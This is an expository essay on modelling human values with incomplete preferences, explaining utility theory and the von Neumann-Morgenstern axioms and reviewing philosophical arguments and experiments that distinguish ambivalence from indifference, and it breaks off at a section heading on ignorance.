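# Modelling Human Values with Ambivalence, Thresholds and Incommensurable Goods

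## What a utility function assumes about a person's values

Decision theory is the study of how a person's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns one number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists use utility functions to describe and predict behaviour, and philosophers use them to work out what a rational person would choose. Utility functions are convenient because the best option is the one with the highest number, and the value of a risky option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

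A person has a utility function only if their preferences meet certain conditions, including that they can rank any two options. Many philosophers and some economists think that people's values often don't meet these conditions. People feel torn between two careers without regarding them as equally good. They ignore differences below a certain size, and there are some goods they would not give up for any amount of a lesser one. Defenders of a single utility function reply that such people have a ranking they have not yet worked out, or that they would be more rational if they had one.

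Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A pays 90 thousand a year and leaves 10 free hours a week, while job B pays 50 thousand and leaves 30 free hours. Two further options, A+ and B+, are the same jobs with 1 thousand more in annual salary.

| Job | Pay (thousand a year) | Free hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 |
| A+ | 91 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 30 |
| B+ | 51 | 30 |

### Preference, indifference and ranking

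To prefer A to B is to regard A as more desirable or more worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the formal theory, which defines preference and indifference using a single relation, "at least as desirable as". A person prefers A to B if A is at least as desirable as B and B is not at least as desirable as A. The person is indifferent if each is at least as desirable as the other. Indifference therefore requires valuing two options exactly equally, so any improvement to one makes it preferred. Someone who is indifferent between A and B, and who likes money, must prefer A plus a dollar to B, and B plus a dollar to A.

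The definitions also allow a case in which neither job is at least as desirable as the other. This is a preference gap, and the standard theory assumes it never occurs.

How strong the assumption is depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On that definition gaps hardly arise, because the person has to take one job or the other, and the one they take counts as preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not follow Samuelson that far, and the prevailing view in economics and psychology treats a preference as a mental evaluation. On that view, a person who signs a contract for job A may clearly prefer it, may be indifferent and have tossed a coin, or may have a gap in their preferences.

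A utility function over a finite set of options exists if and only if the person can rank every pair and the rankings are transitive, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. The numbers represent only the order, so if the person prefers A to B, assigning 2 to A and 1 to B represents this as well as assigning 1,000 and −3.

Numbers that only rank outcomes are useless for averaging. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. If the 5 is raised to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble ranks higher. Evaluating risky options therefore requires numbers that also show how far apart the outcomes are.

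### Measuring a utility with a lottery

In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey derived numerical utilities from preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern also did so in their 1944 book on game theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller whose favourite holiday destination is Cardiff, followed by Bangkok and then Amsterdam. Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. The traveller is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4, which is the lottery's average utility (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

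The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes, but if one temperature gap is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit.

The method assumes that there is some probability at which the traveller finds the lottery and the certain option equally good. For job B, the lottery could be between a poor job (50 thousand and 10 free hours) and an excellent one (90 thousand and 30 free hours). Someone might be sure that a 10% chance of the excellent job is too low to give up B for, and that a 95% chance is high enough, but find no probability in between at which the lottery and B are equally good. The method does not produce a number for that person.

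### The four conditions and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified the conditions under which the method always works. There are four.

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as desirable as B, and B at least as desirable as C, then A is at least as desirable as C.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between a worse option A and a better option C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as desirable as B. It follows that a small enough chance of a much worse outcome can always be compensated.
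- **Independence.** If B is at least as desirable as A, it stays so when each is combined with the same chance of the same third outcome.

The theorem states that a person's preferences between lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average from the holiday example in general form. For a lottery that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, outcome O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, it is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

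Each condition has a role in the theorem's proof. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. Completeness and continuity ensure that every other outcome has a matching lottery between these two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Independence means that replacing each prize in a more complicated lottery with its matching lottery leaves the whole equally desirable. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff becomes a 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam, since 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 7/8. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and transitivity guarantees that ranking lotteries by that chance agrees with the person's preferences.

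The theorem holds in both directions, so if a person violates one of the conditions, no assignment of numbers can represent them as maximising expected utility.

The resulting numbers are also less informative than the word "utility" suggests. They summarise preferences and do not measure pleasure, give an absolute level of value, or allow comparisons between people. Two travellers may both place Bangkok at 3/4 even though one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives.

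Continuity and independence both have critics. Many people say that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 note, and so accept a tiny risk of death. This is good evidence about behaviour but weaker evidence about values, since the pedestrian may not be thinking about the risk.

The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so by independence anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400.

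### Three patterns that do not fit

A person is ambivalent when they are drawn to both options but neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them. The formal counterpart of ambivalence is the preference gap, which conflicts with completeness, the assumption that a person always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. For example, a person may have no preference between A and B, and still have none between B and A+, which is A with an extra thousand. Someone who was indifferent between A and B would choose A+ over B.

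A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference that produces a preference. It conflicts with the transitivity of indifference because, in a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, someone may be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefer the first to the last.

A priority threshold is a level of one good that a person won't go below for any amount of a lesser good. For example, a parent might refuse any job that leaves fewer than 8 free hours a week, whatever the salary. This threshold conflicts with continuity if the parent also refuses every gamble with some chance, however small, of ending up below 8 hours.

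The condition about gambles matters in that last case. A parent who ranks all certain jobs by the 8-hour rule but accepts small risks of breaking it may still have an ordinary utility function, in which extra pay adds less and less utility and never makes up for breaking the rule. No ordinary utility function can represent a lexical ordering, which compares options on the first good and uses the second only to break ties. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that even a weak form of continuity rules out such an ordering.

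### What "incommensurable" means

Writers on these patterns often describe the goods involved as incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so the two are easy to rank even though they are incommensurable. The term is now used much more loosely. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) distinguishes six ideas that go by the name in discussions of value, and most of them are compatible with a utility function.

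| Idea | Applied to pay and free time | Is a complete ranking still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | No job offers the most of both | Yes |
| Irreducibility | The two are not forms of one underlying value, such as pleasure | Yes |
| Trumping | Any amount of free time beats any amount of pay | Yes, though continuity may fail |
| Non-substitutability | Higher pay does not make up for lost time, even if the job is better overall | Yes |
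| No common unit | One job may be better, but not by some number of units | Yes |
| Incomparability | The two jobs stand in no positive relation of value | No |

Chang would reserve "incommensurable" for cases where there is no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* instead calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The second definition suits the modelling of preferences better because it picks out exactly the cases in which a complete ranking breaks down. It also leaves "incomparable" for the narrower claim that no positive value relation holds between the options. Options can then be incommensurable without being incomparable if there is some further relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang argues that there is such a relation, which she calls parity.

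Incommensurability is a claim about the value of the options, whereas ambivalence is a state of the person choosing. A person may be ambivalent between jobs A and B merely because they know too little about either, even though one of them is better.

### Describing people and advising them

A model of someone's values can aim to describe what the person does or to state what they ought to prefer, given their other preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates these two uses of expected utility theory, and adds that economists sometimes want only correct predictions, whatever goes on in the person's head. Evidence against one use may not count against the other. Allais's pairs of choices refute expected utility theory as an exact description of the people who make them, but someone who defends the theory as a standard of rationality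 can answer that those people are making a mistake.

That defence is harder to make for completeness. Completeness is plausible enough when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but much less so when someone has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs only the judgments a person actually makes and does not require a judgment on every pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists accept a compromise from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which permits gaps in a person's preferences if the person could fill them without breaking the other conditions. Someone with no preference between B and either version of job A passes this test, since they could decide that B is better than both. They could not fill the gaps by judging B exactly as good as both A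 and A+, because A+ is better than A.

In the 1953 edition of their book, the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, called it "very dubious" whether treating completeness as valid was an appropriate or even convenient idealisation, as McCarthy and colleagues recall. The statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended expected utility to choices where the probabilities are not given, made completeness part of the first postulate. Savage considered leaving some pairs of options unranked, to express the indecision that people hesitate to call indifference, but guessed that the idea would lead nowhere and would sacrifice much mathematical power. He added that only a serious attempt could settle the matter.

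Eight years later, the game theorist Robert Aumann built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume any two alternatives are comparable. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann described all the conditions as inaccurate descriptions of real life, and singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes this passage and cites twenty later works that drop completeness and keep other standard conditions, many of them replacing the single utility function with a set of functions. McCarthy and colleagues call the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences "beyond dispute". That is too strong if it covers values as well as preferences, since some philosophers still maintain that any two options are comparable in value, and that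 ignorance or the vagueness of words like "better" makes some pairs seem incomparable.

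## How to tell ambivalence from indifference

Someone who says they have no preference between jobs A and B may be indifferent, or they may be ambivalent and have a gap in their preferences. A single choice does not show which, because in either case the person may toss a coin. If one job then gets slightly better, only an indifferent person is sure to take it. Philosophers have used this difference to argue that some options are incommensurable, and economists have designed experiments based on it.

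### The small improvement argument

In the best-known example, from 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz described a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. Raz thought the improved legal career would not be better, so the two original careers are not equally good either.

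Ruth Chang later named this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its general form, where A+ is a slightly better version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated principle that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B because it is better than A, which contradicts line 3. All the comparisons must also use the same standard. A legal career may be better than a musical one for financial security and neither better nor worse for a sense of purpose, so an argument that switches between these standards partway through is invalid.

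Philosophers and decision theorists applied the argument to preferences before they applied it to value. Savage hinted at a version in 1954, R. Duncan Luce published another in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed the argument in 1974. Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to value in the mid-1980s, shortly before Raz did. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The Second Poet is a little better than the First, who is neither better nor worse than the Novelist. Parfit denies that the Second Poet must therefore be better than the Novelist.

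The difference between the two versions matters a good deal for modelling a person's values. Raz's argument is about the careers themselves, and it fails if ignorance or vagueness merely makes them seem incommensurable. The version about preferences is less vulnerable to this objection, because people usually know their own preferences better than the true value of a career. It also proves less, since it shows that the person's ranking has a gap but leaves open why.

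### Testing the two jobs

The interviewer first asks the person to compare A, the better-paid job, with B, which leaves more free time. If the person has no preference, the interviewer offers a choice between A+ and A to check that the person notices the extra thousand and wants it. The interviewer then asks the person to compare A+ with B. Someone who still has no preference was not indifferent between A and B, while someone who now prefers A+ may well have been. The interviewer can repeat the test by adding the thousand to B instead, since an indifferent person would also have to prefer B+ to A.

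The improvement has to be small because a large one, such as raising A's salary to a million, can settle the matter even for someone who is ambivalent. By changing A's salary in steps, the interviewer can measure the range over which the person has no preference. Suppose the person prefers B whenever A pays less than 80 thousand, prefers A whenever it pays more than 115 thousand, and has no preference in between. An indifferent person would switch at a single salary, or within a narrow range if they overlook very small differences in value. A range of 35 thousand is hard to explain that way when the same person readily picks a salary of 91 thousand over one of 90 thousand.

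Ruling out indifference does not establish that the person's values conflict. The person may instead know too little about the jobs, answer erratically, or dislike making decisions of any kind, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation for the lack of preference between A and B | Response to A+ against B | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Prefers A+ | Has no reason to pay to postpone the choice |
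| Gap from conflicting values | Still no preference | Remains torn after learning the relevant facts |
| Ignorance | Still no preference | Forms a preference after learning the relevant facts |
| Noise | Varies from one occasion to the next | Picks one job more often over many repetitions |
| Dislike of deciding | Avoids answering | Avoids easy choices too, such as A+ against A |

### Ambivalence as a state of mind

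Indifference and ambivalence also differ in the desires behind them. Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, distinguishes two versions of the well-known story of Buridan's ass, an animal stuck between two equally attractive options. In al-Ghazali's version, a person stands between two identical dates. The person has one desire and two equally good ways to satisfy it, so this is not ambivalence in any ordinary sense, and a slightly riper date would end the difficulty. In Spinoza's version, the ass is both hungry and thirsty and stands between hay and water. Its two desires conflict, and a little more hay need not settle the choice.

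Razinsky defines ambivalence as holding two opposed attitudes to the same thing at the same time, and holding them as opposed. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, uses the word more narrowly, for the state that underlies a preference gap, and stresses that this is a state of wanting, not a belief about how valuable the options are. In an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a person is torn between a skiing holiday in the Alps and one at the beach, and adding $20 to either does not make them prefer it to the other. Doody treats this insensitivity to "mild sweetening" as the mark of ambivalence.

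Harry Frankfurt, whose work shaped much of the philosophical debate, thought that there is no single answer to what an ambivalent person really wants. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, explain the idea with a reluctant smoker. The smoker wants a cigarette but sides wholly with the desire not to smoke, and so is not ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense, however strong the craving. An ambivalent smoker would side with both desires. Frankfurt called ambivalence a "disease of the will" and thought the cure was to become wholehearted by siding with only one desire.

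If Frankfurt is right, a gap in someone's preferences is a fault to repair, and a model could reasonably treat it as temporary. Feldman and Hazlett disagree. They describe Sergio, who likes his boyfriend David but is put off by David's impatience with ideas. If leaving David would make Sergio miserably lonely, he may be better off ambivalent in the relationship than wholehearted outside it. The example makes it plausible that ambivalence can be good for someone. It is less clear that Sergio has a preference gap, since he strongly prefers the relationship to being alone.

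Razinsky argues, against Frankfurt, that ambivalence need not leave a person unable to act. Michelangelo might have painted *The Creation of Adam* while judging both that God touches human beings and that God does not, and the small space between the two hands could express both judgments. People can also act mainly on one side of a conflict while still feeling the other. Mixed feelings can therefore exist alongside a clear preference, so finding them is not enough to show a gap in a person's preferences.

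*In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (Gunnarsson, 2014) gives the definition closest to a preference gap. An ambivalent person deciding whether to become a physicist or a dancer does not, all things considered, favour either career or find the two equally worth pursuing. Gunnarsson adds that both options must matter deeply to the person and that one must undermine the values the other promotes, as when an FBI agent goes undercover in the Mafia and comes to value the criminal life. Jobs A and B do not conflict in that way, because earning more does not undermine the value of free time, but for modelling purposes it is enough that the person neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good.

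This definition also explains why regret is poor evidence of ambivalence. Someone may conclude that B is the better job, take it, and still mind losing 40 thousand a year. Gunnarsson calls this "residual ambivalence" and notes that it is not strictly ambivalence, because the person has reached a verdict. A single utility function can easily represent them by giving B the higher total even though A scores higher on pay, and the sense of loss reflects that difference in pay. A gap also does not always come with distress. A person can be unable to rank two good holidays and look forward happily to whichever they take.

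### Measuring mixed feelings

Psychologists had the same problem when they measured attitudes on a single scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. People with strong feelings on both sides mark the middle, and so do people with hardly any feelings. In the 1970s the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two. Respondents rate how positive they feel about something while ignoring its bad points, and then how negative they feel while ignoring its good ones.

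If P is the positive score and N the negative score, a common index of ambivalence is

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|.

The first part is the average strength of the two feelings, and the second subtracts the difference between them. If each scale runs from 1 to 4, scores of 4 and 4 give an index of 4, and scores of 1 and 1 give an index of 1. A single scale that subtracts negative feelings from positive ones would give zero for both pairs. Someone with strong positive feelings and weak negative ones, scoring 4 and 1, gets 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The index is therefore high only when both feelings are strong and about equally so.

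The index measures feelings about one option, whereas a preference gap involves two. A person could score 4 on job A, because they love the salary and hate the hours, and still prefer it to a job they simply dislike. In Hare's example, someone might have only good feelings about both holidays, and so score low on each, yet be unable to rank them. The scales help separate strong mixed feelings from apathy, but they do not replace the improvement test.

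### The limits of ordinary choice data

Economists who study whether people have complete preferences often start by looking for contradictions in records of their choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets whose prices kept changing. Each asset paid out in a different state of the world, and people knew the exact probability of only one of the states. Only 20 (13%) made choices that were perfectly consistent with maximising a well-behaved utility function.

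The other 87% do not necessarily have gaps in their preferences. A person with a gap may choose one way today and another way tomorrow, but so may a person with a complete ranking who misreads a price or moves the cursor too far. Dembo and colleagues measured how serious the contradictions were by how much of the budget each person in effect wasted through them, but this measure doesn't identify what caused the contradictions.

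Systematic inconsistency is somewhat more informative. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reviews studies in which people's apparent preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. Researchers can ask people to choose between two options, or they can use matching, in which people give the figure that would make the options equally good. Someone might say that A would have to pay 85 thousand to be as good as B, which implies that they prefer A at 90 thousand, but then choose B over A at 90 thousand. The psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues studied preferences between two programmes for dealing with a polluted beach. They expected people to favour the programme that did better on pollution more often when choosing than when matching, because choosing draws attention to the most prominent consideration. Random slips would not produce a consistent difference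 in one direction. But the difference fits two accounts equally well. People may have no settled ranking and build one when a researcher asks, or they may have a complete ranking for each way of asking.

In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) propose a method for cases where researchers have only totals, such as vote counts, and cannot question anyone further. They give every option an upper and a lower utility for each person, which allows for pairs that the person cannot rank. They show that researchers can use an instrumental variable, an outside factor unrelated to how people value the options, to refute the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. They apply the method to Ohio's 2018 mid-term elections. Such a refutation would show that some people cannot rank every pair, but would not identify those people.

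### Paying to postpone a choice

Experimenters can learn more if they let people decline to choose. Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by taking either, so they have no reason to pay to delay the choice, but someone with a gap in their preferences might. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone choices between lotteries at a small cost and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". They still found that people were averse to risk after allowing for this incompleteness.

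People had a week between postponing and choosing, so they may have postponed because they expected their tastes to change, wanted to keep their options open, or hoped to work out what they preferred. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) raise these objections to postponement experiments in general.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. They picked five similarly priced headsets with different strengths. One, for example, was wireless but from a little-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible sets of two to five headsets. In the conventional half of the design, they had to pick a headset every time. In the other half, they could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one set for each participant, who made a final choice from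 it, and one participant in four won the headset they chose.

In the 2013–14 experiment, winners started with £7 and lost £1 for postponing or £4 for changing their minds. In 2018, they started with £8 and lost 50p for postponing or £6 for changing their minds. People in the 2013–14 experiment could try out the headsets before the final choice, so paying £1 to postpone might have been a sensible way to learn more. In 2018 they could not, which removes that motive.

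People who were free to postpone were generally more consistent in the choices they made. A model with incomplete preferences also fitted the behaviour of most people who sometimes postponed better than a complete ranking did. In this model, a person chooses an option if it beats all the others on offer and otherwise postpones. These results are what one would expect if people answer arbitrarily when they are forced to choose and have no preference.

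Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponement alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. The people who postponed scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, which could reflect a gap in their preferences or a general dislike of deciding. There was also some evidence that people in the conventional half became more consistent as the experiment went on, simply by thinking about the headsets, so part of what looked like a gap may have been unfinished deliberation.

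### Letting people say that they do not know

A more direct approach is to give people separate answers for "I am indifferent" and "I do not know which I prefer". But it is hard to give them a reason to answer truthfully. If the experimenter tosses a coin whenever someone says "I do not know", a person who likes leaving things to chance will say it to get the coin toss.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided the coin toss. They asked people to rank pairs of lotteries and used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, leaving out any answers of "I do not know". They then used the estimate to predict what each person would choose in a question that person never saw, and paid them according to the prediction. Participants therefore had a reason to rank the pairs they were sure about and leave unranked those where a guess would distort the estimate.

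More than 1,300 people took part online. The lotteries depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a set future date would be a verb. One lottery, for instance, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they could not rank two lotteries. These people gave that answer in about 7% of their comparisons, which amounted to about 3% of all comparisons.

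Several details suggest that people meant what they said. They gave this answer mostly for lotteries that were far apart, took longest over it, and used it differently from the answer for indifference. The share of people reporting at least one gap also rose sharply, to 76%, when Nielsen and Rigotti made the lotteries more complex and ambiguous.

Gaps could have come from uncertainty about the word of the day or about how much risk to take. Nielsen and Rigotti asked people how likely the word was to be a verb and whether they were certain of their estimate. Among the 47% who were uncertain, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of the rest. In another treatment they told people the probability, and the same share reported gaps. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from people's tastes rather than ignorance of the facts, and this is some of the better evidence for such gaps.

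Nielsen and Rigotti draw a bolder conclusion from a second set of answers, in which the same people compared the same lotteries again but could not say that they were indifferent or did not know. Violations of transitivity were far more common this time, and the gaps and ties that people had reported earlier accounted for about a third of the violations. 95% of people also reversed at least one clear preference that they had stated when those two options were available. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as indirectly revealed gaps, which leaves only 2% of people with no gaps.

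The 95% figure is weak evidence for gaps. One reversal is enough to put a person in this group, and anyone who answers many questions is likely to slip at least once. The reversals did cluster on the questions where other people reported gaps, which lends some support, but people would also slip more often when two lotteries are nearly equal in value. The 39% who reported a gap when they could have reported indifference are stronger evidence.

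Halevy and colleagues question even that figure, because the payment scheme does not strictly reward truthful answers. They add that participants had no way to indicate to the estimating program that they preferred a random mixture to either lottery. Someone with that preference might have answered "I do not know" for lack of a better option.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Other economists have let people in experiments leave their choice to chance. Suppose a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing how many balls of each colour it holds, or can take a lottery with a known chance of winning the same prize. The experimenter raises that known chance in steps. At each step the person can take the bet, take the lottery, or let a random device choose.

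This is the small improvement test with probabilities in place of salaries. If the person is indifferent between the bet and a 45% lottery, they should prefer a 46% lottery to the bet. An indifferent person would leave the choice to chance at one step at most, so leaving it to chance over a range of steps requires another explanation.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used this design and found that about half their participants behaved in a way that conflicts with standard models of complete preferences. These models assume certainty independence, meaning that combining each of two options with the same sure thing does not change their ranking. A defender of completeness could drop that assumption instead and say that the participants had complete preferences and liked to randomise. Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran a second experiment to measure what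 people would pay to leave the choice to chance. Someone who preferred a random mixture to either option should pay at least a little for it, while someone with a gap in their preferences might use the random device but pay nothing.

About half the participants again behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also rules out three other explanations of the pattern: mistakes, distorted weighting of probabilities, and intransitive indifference, in which the person cannot tell neighbouring options apart. A refusal to pay for random choice is still not conclusive, since a person may like it but not enough to pay even the smallest sum.

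Halevy and colleagues studied the same problem without relying on payment. They had 218 people bet on which of two shapes had the larger area. In each of 12 rounds, participants answered three questions. For each shape, they stated what known chance of winning would be as good as betting on it, giving either a single number or a range. For the third question, they chose between the two bets and could mix them in any proportion.

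People with ordinary expected-utility preferences would give two single numbers that add up to 100%, and would mix the bets only if both numbers were 50%. But someone with complete preferences can reasonably mix the bets at other numbers too, as a hedge. Exactly one of the two bets wins, so tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees a 50% chance of winning whatever the shapes are like. A person who dislikes unknown odds may prefer that guarantee to either bet.

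Hedging cannot explain every answer. Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both the left and right shapes. When the computer draws a lottery inside the range, the person receives an even chance of the bet or the lottery. By including 54% in both ranges, they show that they like this mixture at least as much as the 54% lottery for each shape. If they have complete and transitive preferences and like hedging, they must also like an even chance of the two mixtures at least as much as the 54% lottery. This gives them a quarter chance of each bet and a half chance of the lottery. One of the bets always wins, so the total chance of winning is 1/4 + 1/2 × 54% = 52%. The person would be ranking a 52% chance of a prize at least as high as a 54% chance of the same prize. Nobody who wants the prize does that, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

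Halevy and colleagues' broadest test assumes even less about transitivity than this derivation, so more answers pass it. People gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those rounds their answers failed even this test. Of all the rounds in which people mixed the two bets, Halevy and colleagues attributed 32% to indifference and 38% to hedging. They read the remaining 30%, which fitted neither, as incomplete preferences. They regard 30% as a minimum, because people without a complete ranking may still give answers that a complete ranking could explain.

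A comparison between squares and rectangles shows that indifference and incompleteness are distinct. One round had two squares, and another had two rectangles with practically the same areas as the squares. Both pairs were about equally hard to judge, with no statistically significant difference in success rates.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Gave exactly 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
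| Gave at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Failed the broad test of complete preferences | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

A person can compare two squares by the length of one side, but one rectangle may be taller while another is wider. People mostly treated the bets as equal when there was a single attribute, and more often gave a range when there were two attributes that pointed in different directions. Jobs A and B also have two such attributes, with pay favouring one job and free time the other.

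The resemblance is limited because everyone in the experiment wanted to win money and knew that the larger shape would win it. Measuring the shapes would have settled every choice, so the gaps were in what people believed. The experiment shows that people sometimes cannot rank options under uncertainty, and that indifference and hedging do not explain all such cases. It does not show conflict between values, which could persist after a person has learned all the facts.

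### How much indifference can explain

The strongest opposing evidence comes from experiments that let people express indifference. Most choice experiments make people pick exactly one option, so an indifferent person's picks may look inconsistent when they aren't. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick as many options as they liked from each of 50 sets of gift cards. Anyone who picked everything in a set received one of the options at random, so picking everything made sense only if they liked all the options equally. About 72% of people came close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of those were indifferent between at least two options.

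The incentives work as intended for people who have a utility function. Someone with a gap between two pairs of gift cards might also pick both, because neither seems worse. Adding £1 to one of the pairs would have helped tell these people apart from indifferent people, but the experiment did not include this step.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested whether indifference explains why people change their minds when they face the same choice again. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of lotteries five times each. People received no feedback and could postpone any decision for a fee of 50 pence or 50 cents. Dohmen and Gerasimou then merged each person's answers, counting every lottery the person had ever picked from a set as acceptable, and checked whether all of that person's merged answers fitted a single ranking with ties.

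Eighty people (26%) were fully consistent with a ranking, 46 of them only because the ranking could contain ties. An economist who insisted on strict preferences would have classed these 46, more than half of the group, as inconsistent.

Merging answers can make a gap look like a tie only if the experiment includes no improved version of an option that would reveal the gap. Suppose a person alternates between A and B, and between A+ and B, but always takes A+ over A. Merging would make B tie with both A and A+. That conflicts with the preference for A+ over A, so the person would fail the test. The result is good evidence that indifference is common and that researchers who ignore it will find too much inconsistency, but it doesn't explain the other 74% of people.

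Some of the remaining inconsistency disappeared with practice. The share of people whose answers within a round fitted a strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. The average time per decision fell from 20.7 to 8.1 seconds. Since people learned nothing new about the lotteries, much of the early inconsistency must have been noise or unfinished thinking.

Postponement did not decline in the same way. In every round, 15% or 16% of people paid to put off at least one decision. They postponed 192 times for the hardest pair of lotteries and only 13 times for a pair in which one lottery was plainly better, so a general dislike of deciding does not explain the result. Twenty people postponed the hardest pair on all five occasions. Dohmen and Gerasimou connect this to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" gaps in a person's ranking, which would close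 with more thought or information, and "assertive" gaps, where the person holds that the options cannot be ranked. Paying to postpone the same choice five times looks more like an assertive gap.

The design of the lotteries casts some doubt on that reading. Dohmen and Gerasimou made the hardest pair by halving every chance of winning a prize in two simpler lotteries. Under the independence condition, a person should be able to rank both pairs or neither. Yet people postponed the simpler pair only 59 times, 133 fewer than the hardest pair. The hardest pair had awkward probabilities such as 17.5% and was worth half as much on average, so many of the extra postponements probably came from people who did not think the calculation was worth the effort.

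## What a gap in someone's ranking may mean

The person choosing between jobs A and B had no preference as long as A paid between 80 and 115 thousand. This implies a range of exchange rates between money and time. Job B pays 50 thousand and leaves 20 more free hours a week than A. Someone who found the two jobs equally good with A at 80 thousand would value each extra free hour per week at 1.5 thousand a year. With A at 115 thousand, the figure would be 3.25 thousand. At A's actual salary of 90 thousand, any rate below 2 thousand favours A and any rate above it favours B.

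Philosophers disagree about what explains such a range. There may be one correct rate that the person does not know, it may be vague which rate is correct, or there may be no correct rate. Most of the debate is about the value of the options rather than anyone's preferences, but a modeller can ask the same question about what the jobs are worth by the person's own standards.

### Ignorance

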